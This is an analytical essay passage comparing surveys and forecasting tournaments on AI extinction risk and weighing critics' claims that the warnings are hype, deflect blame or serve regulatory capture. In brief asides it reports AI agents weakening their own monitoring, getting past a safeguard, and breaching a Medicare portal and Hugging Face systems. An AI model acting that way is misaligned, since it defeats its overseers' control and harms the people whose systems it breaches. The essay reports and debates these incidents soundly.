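The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey. The 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in California.

| | University College London | Grace and colleagues |
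|---|---|---|
| Date | June and July 2024 | October 2023 |
| Invited | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online since 2020 | About 18,500 authors of 2022 papers at six leading venues |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| Answers | 4,260 analysed | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 4% to 8%, depending on who counts | 15% |
| Question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | How likely is AI to cause extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power? |
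| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median of 5% |

The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents above it and half below. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses answers from 4.3%.

Suppose a hundred researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to flood elections with false stories. If 97 of them worry most about the false stories and the other three about extinction, the London question would give 3% for existential risk, the share who worry about it most, while Grace's would give 5%, the probability they assign to it. Grace's respondents fit this pattern. When she asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. In a ranking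 by extreme concern, biased AI making injustice worse came sixth, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh.

The London result is also a weak basis for dismissing only one of the two worries, because just 4.5% of researchers named bias (8% of women and 4% of men). Even the most common answer, malicious use, was given by only 10.6%.

The figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives a total of up to about 10%, or less if some answers fell into several categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also found that few people who wrote about misuse described a specific use, so they may have meant anything from an engineered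 plague to cheating in an exam.

### How the wording moved the answers

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question, and asked nearly everyone a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than people.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
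| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate doubled when the question mentioned loss of control, probably because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Writers can therefore quote either 19% or 5% from the same survey, depending on how alarming a figure they want.

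Wording had an even larger effect on dates. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents also gave much earlier dates when asked for the year in which something would become 50% likely than when asked how likely it would be by a given year.

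Members of the public can shift their estimates far more. In a separate study, college graduates' median estimate of the extinction risk from AI fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when researchers told them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, before asking. AI Impacts doubts in its *FAQ* that AI researchers would shift as far, because those who had thought most about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than the others'. It also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters, so saying that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction overstates the result.

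### Who answered

If worried researchers are more likely to respond, a survey will exaggerate how worried researchers are. Suppose a fifth of all researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. If 30% of the worried group respond but only 10% of the others do, the average answer will be about 9%, although the true average is 4.8%. The median would be 1% in both cases, because worried researchers would still be a minority of respondents. This bias therefore affects the median less than the mean here, though a stronger bias could move the median too.

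Grace has good evidence that the bias was small. Her invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This last result raises a different problem, though, because people who have thought little about a subject have no special insight into it, and by "5%" they may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

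O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and because it treats researchers as able to foresee the future. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI risk. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

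The London team's survey raises the same doubts. It had a lower response rate and offered no payment to attract people with little interest in the subject, and the team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Grace ran her survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Both surveys predate the AI agents that misbehaved in 2026.

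### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years ahead. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

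| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about thirty AI experts answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a margin of error from 0.49% to 10% for the experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause mass death, and less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe puts the chance of that second step at roughly 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

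The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes nine of the sceptics as superforecasters. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report in *Why They Disagree* that more structured debate still produced little convergence.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 covered subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge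 and reading.

This record gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that they are better at predicting, or the specialists' 3% on the grounds that they know the subject. It matters more that both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If either group's estimate of extinction risk relied on that expectation, it was probably too low.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have done better recently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%. Their median predictions for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. This is a reason to take their views on the speed of AI progress seriously, but they could still be wrong about how AI will affect the world.

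Waiting will not settle the disagreement about extinction either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100 and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would fit both forecasts almost equally well.

### The panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

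Both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations since 2025. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9, experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months without a persuasion tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts' median estimate of the chance of this by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Quoting the 10% without saying that it assumes rapid progress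 would be misleading.

The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. So the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimates of extinction in 2022, still think serious harm from AI is likely. Some panellists expected disasters of this size to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

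Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In the spring survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. Among Grace's respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Whose expertise counts

Selection affects who enters a profession as well as who answers a survey. People who think AI could kill everyone have a stronger reason to become AI safety researchers than people who find the idea silly. We should therefore expect AI safety researchers to be worried, and their worry would be weak evidence even if every one of them answered the survey. The opposite selection may occur among researchers who make AI more capable, since people who think this work could end the world may refuse to do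 it.

The tournament's specialists were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that puts much money and effort into preventing AI catastrophe, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This selection effect is clearest among volunteers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among attendees of an event at Harvard University, on a question adapted from the one for which Grace's respondents gave a median of 5%.

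Excluding everyone who has studied the danger would be no better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but their scepticism could also be why they don't know them, since people who find the first argument they hear unconvincing seldom learn the rest.

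People who build AI systems know how training goes wrong and how well anyone understands the result, which helps them judge whether a system will pursue goals nobody intended. But they have no special knowledge of whether governments would respond to a warning, how an epidemic spreads or how an army would fight back. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed because he misjudged hospitals rather than image recognition. The tournament's nuclear and biological specialists, who know more about mass casualties than about software, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%.

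No single profession has expertise in every part of the argument. A better estimate would come from asking AI researchers about the systems, security specialists about attacks and public health specialists about survival, then having people with good forecasting records combine the answers.

### Where the reasoning diverges

To find out why informed people disagree, Koçak and colleagues studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to list the claims, stated or unstated, behind each guest's conclusions and to sort those claims into current facts, forecasts, causes and effects, definitions, and values. The researchers then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests to find the claims that clashed. If one clash depended on another, they traced it to the underlying disagreement.

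The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs. About 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree on what AI can do now. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves, and thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

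A podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give an interviewer may not be their actual reasons. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the models have to infer them and can easily miss them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but their review tested how well the models extracted the arguments, not how they classified the disagreements. The Institute's 2023 debates give the result some independent support, because the dispute there was also traced mainly to forecasts and causes.

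The result is encouraging because evidence can change people's minds about causes and forecasts more easily than about values. It also means that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% may disagree about only one question, such as whether people would get a second chance.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The surveys are good evidence of expert opinion. They show that some people who work on AI take extinction seriously, but that there is no expert consensus that it is likely. They also show that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is high but far from unique among AI researchers.

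These surveys and forecasts are poor evidence about the size of the risk. Depending on the group and the wording, the median estimates for extinction or something similar run from 0.38% to 10%, a factor of about 26, and nobody has a record of forecasting such events. A larger sample would measure the typical guess more precisely without making it more accurate. Carlsmith's original total was also about 5%, but this adds little support because his figure covers a different outcome and period, and Grace's respondents may have heard numbers like his before they answered.

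Forecasts of nearer events deserve more weight because people can check them. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would happen by 2050. If one does, they gave a one-in-four chance that the first would come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by 2031 roughly 15%. One such forecast proves little, but as a panel answers many questions of this kind over several years, readers will be able to check whether the people who worry most about AI have predicted its dangers more accurately than everyone else.

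## Judging how the warnings are framed and what motives lie behind them

Surveys can measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, but not why they describe the danger as they do or what they gain by doing so. Several of the best-known critics focus on these questions. They argue that the usual warnings mislead people about who is to blame, who is an expert and who will suffer. Many add that the warnings make money for the companies that issue them.

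### A rogue system or a faulty product

Gebru thinks a company that says its model has "gone rogue" is making an excuse. In *Wired* in September 2026, she compared an AI failure to a bridge collapse. After a collapse, investigators ask who designed, built and inspected the bridge, and nobody blames the bridge itself.

In October she discussed the Hugging Face breach with the Chinese news site The Paper. She said OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them, and the models did what they had been trained to do. The researchers had failed to isolate the test environment from the internet. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* likewise argues that such incidents are not stunts, but that talk of rogue AI is spin that obscures poor security. Years earlier, Gebru had told The Markup that describing models in human terms lets companies give up responsibility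 for building safe systems.

Gebru also thinks the wording changes how people use AI. The Paper asked her about American reports that a military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. The crew was preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that AI had written the report on it. Gebru said that talk of a "machine god" persuades people to trust these systems in dangerous settings. In her view, both the companies that oversell the systems and the users who act on unchecked intelligence are responsible.

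The bridge comparison is right about responsibility, because a company chooses what to train and how to contain it. But studying how something failed does not excuse its makers. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, and engineers had to learn how such bridges move in wind before they could build safer ones. AI agents need the same kind of study, and they can also act in ways a bridge can't. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring, for example, found a way past a safeguard while carrying out routine instructions. Investigators who asked only who had left the gap open would not learn why the agents used it.

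Alex Turner, lead author of the theorem about shutdown, and the journalist Kelsey Piper have both replied directly to Gebru. People who fear loss of control can accept her view of liability and Jerry Kaplan's, but they have reason to doubt that liability is enough. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

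### Who counts as an expert

Ball was dismayed that the press asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Reporters assumed that the people who make the technology must understand it best. He blames the industry for cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He thinks working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator.

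Gebru goes further and gives no credence to what people who come out of these companies say. She told The Paper that if they have a finding, they should publish it with their data and code so other researchers can check it. She adds that technical knowledge doesn't prevent people from making wild forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his work with a statistical method called hidden Markov models, wrote in 2012 that these models would lead to the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence far exceeds that of people.

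Ball calls Coxon a junior researcher. Marcus, who is just as sceptical about extinction by 2030, thinks it absurd to call Coxon entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. In his view, Coxon could report what his colleagues believed but had no special knowledge of how a war between people and machines would go.

This is a better rule than Gebru's. Publication is the right standard for a claim about how models work, but outsiders would learn of many failures late or never if they ignored every insider. It also matters whether others can confirm what an insider reports. The Australian government could confirm that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, but nobody can confirm a forecast of extinction.

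Many of the people who warn of catastrophe don't work for AI companies. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. David Krueger, an academic who founded the campaign group Evitable, uses the language that Gebru dislikes. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) warns of rogue systems, but he also argues that the public cannot rely on the companies. In May 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI and said that the world's richest people were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The sociologist Alex Hanna, who presents the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with Bender, was disappointed to see Sanders "going deeper and deeper into the doomer space". Futrelle (2026), also on the left, concludes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

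Ball says the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. But he also traces it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies did not invent the idea, though they spread it, and reporters often went to them first.

Academic writing on the subject also has weaknesses. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to Human-IST's summary, also titled *AI going rogue?* (2026), the reviewers found a fragmented debate full of bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe becomes unavoidable. They also found that many papers treated AI as a person. These findings are a fair warning about the average paper, but they do not show that the best arguments fail. Some of those arguments, such as Carlsmith's,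 first circulated outside the journals.

### Whose safety

Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. By her account, he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Gebru thinks billionaires fear the end of the world because they are too privileged to imagine anything else hurting them.

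Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, raises a related objection in a remark quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She lists people whom AI already puts at risk, including low-wage workers, Black people and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else do not count until then.

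In *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked on whose terms AI safety was being defined. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research on advanced AI while cutting teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical research alone could not deal with either kind of danger, because the harm an AI system does also depends on the institutions and people around it.

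Defenders of the warnings can answer that "humanity" includes everyone on Whittaker's list. The poor would probably suffer first in a catastrophe that fell short of extinction, since they have the least money to protect themselves. This counters the suggestion that extinction is only a rich person's problem, but it doesn't address Lazar and Nelson's objection. A company might call a model safe because it refuses to help with a bioweapon and stays inside its sandbox, while an employer uses the same model to reject job applicants unfairly. A claim that a system is safe therefore needs to specify which harms it covers and who is protected from them.

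### The ideologies behind the field

In a broader critique published in 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task, grew out of seven overlapping movements. They call these TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements broadly share a hope that technology will transform or surpass the human species. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that many people belonged to several of the movements, and that spelling out each person's connections throughout the paper would have been unmanageable.

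Gebru's main interest was eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The paper traces transhumanism, a word popularised by the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society, back to 20th-century eugenicists. Gebru and Torres think that old ideas about ranking people by intelligence survive in the plan to build something more intelligent than everyone.

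They also object to how longtermists count lives, because counting this way can make almost any present injustice look trivial. Longtermism holds that improving the far future is a top moral priority. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives (10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>).

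But the extinction worry does not depend on longtermism. If Hubinger's 10% were right, the expected number of deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive would be about 800 million, which would be reason to care even for someone who gave no weight to future generations.

The history of an idea cannot show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, the statistical method that ProPublica's reporters used to look for racial bias in COMPAS. The history can show why a group finds certain conclusions appealing, which is a reason to check the group's assumptions closely.

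The paper's argument from engineering is stronger and doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against a stated purpose and stated conditions. A system meant to do everything for everyone has neither, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for defined tasks. Many AI safety researchers would accept the premise about testing, because they too doubt that anyone can show that a superintelligence is safe before using it.

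In a passage reprinted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), Bender and Hanna say that people who fear AI and people who promote it both think that AI is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be good for people who make the right choices. This description fits the heads of several AI companies well, but it does not fit Soares and Yudkowsky, who want everyone to stop building superintelligence and expect no good outcome from it.

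### Fear as a sales pitch

Gebru told Duran that the warnings carry a coded message: AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls the alarms part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks the phrase "artificial intelligence" was a sales pitch from the beginning. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she says the scientists who introduced it in 1956 needed a label that would unite their different projects and appeal to funders.

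These critics mostly don't accuse the insiders of lying. Ball and Marcus think the insiders are sincere, and Gebru compares their belief to a secular religion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says the warnings can help sell shares even if the risks are real, whether or not anyone intends that. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market listings that might value them at a trillion dollars, and investors who pay that much expect an extraordinarily powerful product.

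Even if warnings about AI help sell it, there is little evidence that companies issue them for that purpose. Serazio has studied more than 70 television advertisements for AI, and the ones he describes offer help with book clubs and fan letters. If companies thought fear attracted customers, they would presumably use it in their advertisements. Coxon also wrote that many executives soften their language for the press and sound more afraid in private. If the warnings were marketing, executives would probably sound more afraid in public, although Coxon is an insider and outsiders cannot check what he heard.

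Marcus, who makes the second claim, believes that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts that AI will kill everybody. In his view, the people who gave the warnings helped create a dangerous concentration of power, and the safety research they funded has not yet solved the central problem.

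The early history supports him. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to leaving AI to other companies. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Gebru points out that Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long feared AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

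Marcus's claim about the later billions is much harder to establish. Warnings and investment both grew as the models improved, so investors may have been responding to the improvements rather than the warnings. Fear may have helped start some AI companies, but investors evidently did not need it to keep investing. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world during the same boom, even though its head dismisses the extinction forecasts.

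Some versions of the sales-pitch theory fit whatever happens. Gebru told Duran that companies were talking up the danger ahead of their listings, and that they were now using it as an excuse to postpone those listings. Either claim could be true, but if both a listing and a delay count as signs of self-interest, neither can test the theory. A critic could test it by saying in advance what a self-interested company would never do.

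### Writing the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency that should protect the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of AI companies use the term for at least two strategies, and these lead to opposite predictions.

A large company may want strict rules because its rivals can't afford them. If meeting a rule costs every company $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. On this theory, the biggest companies should support costly laws.

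Alternatively, a company may want to avoid binding rules by offering to police itself, which is Gebru's main charge. She told The Paper that an executive who calls a model too powerful is really telling the government not to get in the company's way, because the government would not want a rival to have the model. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) similarly argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both regulation and opposition. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) use the term "decoys" for debates that lead critics away from holding the industry to account.

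The lobbying record fits the second strategy better. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The following month *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The bill would have required safety plans from developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. That threshold would have spared almost every start-up, so a company that wanted only to burden its smaller rivals had little use for the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got some changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

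The companies have since moved further apart on regulation, and no single account of what they want can explain their political donations. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws on AI. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

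Gebru's best evidence came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Goodman lists Musk, Amodei, Brockman and Huang among those present. After weeks of warnings about the end of humanity, the companies had accepted no new legal duty. Gebru called the event a performance and said she had predicted that the warnings would lead to self-regulation.

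### The money in dismissing the danger

People who say the danger is exaggerated may profit from saying so. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared those who warn about AI to supporters of Prohibition in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because they sold illegal drink. Andreessen thinks AI has its Baptists, who sincerely fear it, and its bootleggers, who want rules that protect them from competition. He added that AI safety experts and AI ethicists earn their living by spreading alarm, so people should discount what they say.

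By the same test, people should discount what Andreessen says. His firm invests in AI companies, and limits on AI could reduce the value of those investments. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, so Huang has an obvious reason to reject a forecast that might persuade governments to slow the industry.

Officials have motives too, since a government that regards AI as a race has reason to play down anything that might make it stop. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and advised governments to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a technology investor, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. At the White House signing, Trump spoke of keeping the country's "very big lead".

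Sacks and Gebru make nearly the same accusation against Anthropic but draw opposite conclusions. He wanted fewer rules for AI companies, while she wants the government to enforce existing laws against them. Even if both are right about the company's motives, a government would still need other grounds for deciding what to do.

| Who | What they tend to say | What they might gain | What it might cost them |
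|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Our technology could be catastrophic | Prestige, investment, gentle rules | Lawsuits, bans, worried customers |
| AI safety groups | The danger is urgent | Donations and influence | Ridicule if nothing happens |
| Investors and chipmakers | The danger is exaggerated | Fewer limits on what they can sell | Blame after a disaster |
| Governments in a race | Rivals are the greater danger | Growth and military power | Harm to their own citizens |
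| Critics of the industry | Extinction talk is hype | Readers and support for other causes | Credibility if systems prove dangerous |

Critics and campaigners also receive money, though much less. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote a bestseller about extinction, and Bender and Hanna wrote *The AI Con*. Marcus estimates that the people he calls Doomers have raised perhaps a billion dollars.

### What the companies did when it cost them something

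Almost everyone gains something from the position they hold, so what people do is better evidence of their motives than a list of their interests. Actions that hurt whoever takes them are the most informative. OpenAI gave up or delayed income from a finished model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. A company that treated safety purely as advertising would have been more likely to release the model with a frightening press statement.

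On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Brockman had helped fund the campaign against state laws a year earlier, so either he had changed his mind or he preferred limits that companies negotiate themselves.

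The details leave room for suspicion. OpenAI's own chief scientist suggested the measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. An agreement among the leading companies could also protect their lead by holding back companies that are catching up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan works for a competitor, but readers can check his objection without trusting him. The proposal will be better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity if the company accepts outside inspection, or keeps to a limit when a rival does not.

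The warnings have also brought the companies legal trouble. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit cites company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. Evidence that a manufacturer knew of a danger usually helps the people suing it, so leaders whose only aim was to escape liability would have had good reason not to make such statements in public.

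The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also shown an interest. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly wanted documents about incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

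The FTC is using existing law, as Gebru wants. If the companies hoped that talk of rogue models would distract officials from their legal duties, the talk failed in this case. This failure is only weak evidence of what they hoped, because people often misjudge the effects of what they say, but it does count against the idea that extinction talk reliably protects the industry.

### What a motive can show

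Knowing a speaker's motive helps a listener decide how much to trust a warning, but the motive doesn't change the danger. Smoke alarm companies, for example, profit when people are afraid of fire, and fire is still dangerous.

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends partly on the expert's motives. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. An expert with nothing to gain would give a warning 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing that warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. If the expert instead profits from alarm and would give the warning 80% of the time in either case, the warning is not evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall.

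A warning that hurts the speaker can deserve extra weight. If an executive would give such a warning 40% of the time when the danger was serious and only 5% of the time when it was not, hearing it should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 10% to about 47%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If Huang would dismiss the danger whatever the facts were, his dismissal gives no reason to feel safer.

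Motives matter most when listeners have to take someone's word. Outsiders have to rely heavily on a company's honesty when it describes how an unreleased model behaved in a private test. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's six premises, so his job at Anthropic neither strengthens nor weakens them. Critics who explain why executives might exaggerate give a reason to demand evidence, but they still have to answer the arguments already made public.

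The independence of outside evaluators therefore matters. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic described giving six people from METR nearly the same access as employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. But Gebru told The Paper that METR and Anthropic share funders, friends and a way of thinking about risk, and that experienced cybersecurity specialists should inspect the companies' security practices instead. A company that wanted people to believe its warnings could give access to both METR and cybersecurity specialists.

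## Testing whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Even sincere warnings about extinction could do damage if they drew attention and money away from people already harmed by AI systems. Critics have argued for years that this happens, and defenders of the warnings have denied it, usually without figures on either side. Some researchers have begun to test the claim.

### From the pause letter to September 2026

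The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms predates the public alarm about chatbots. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract people from pressing issues. One said that these stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

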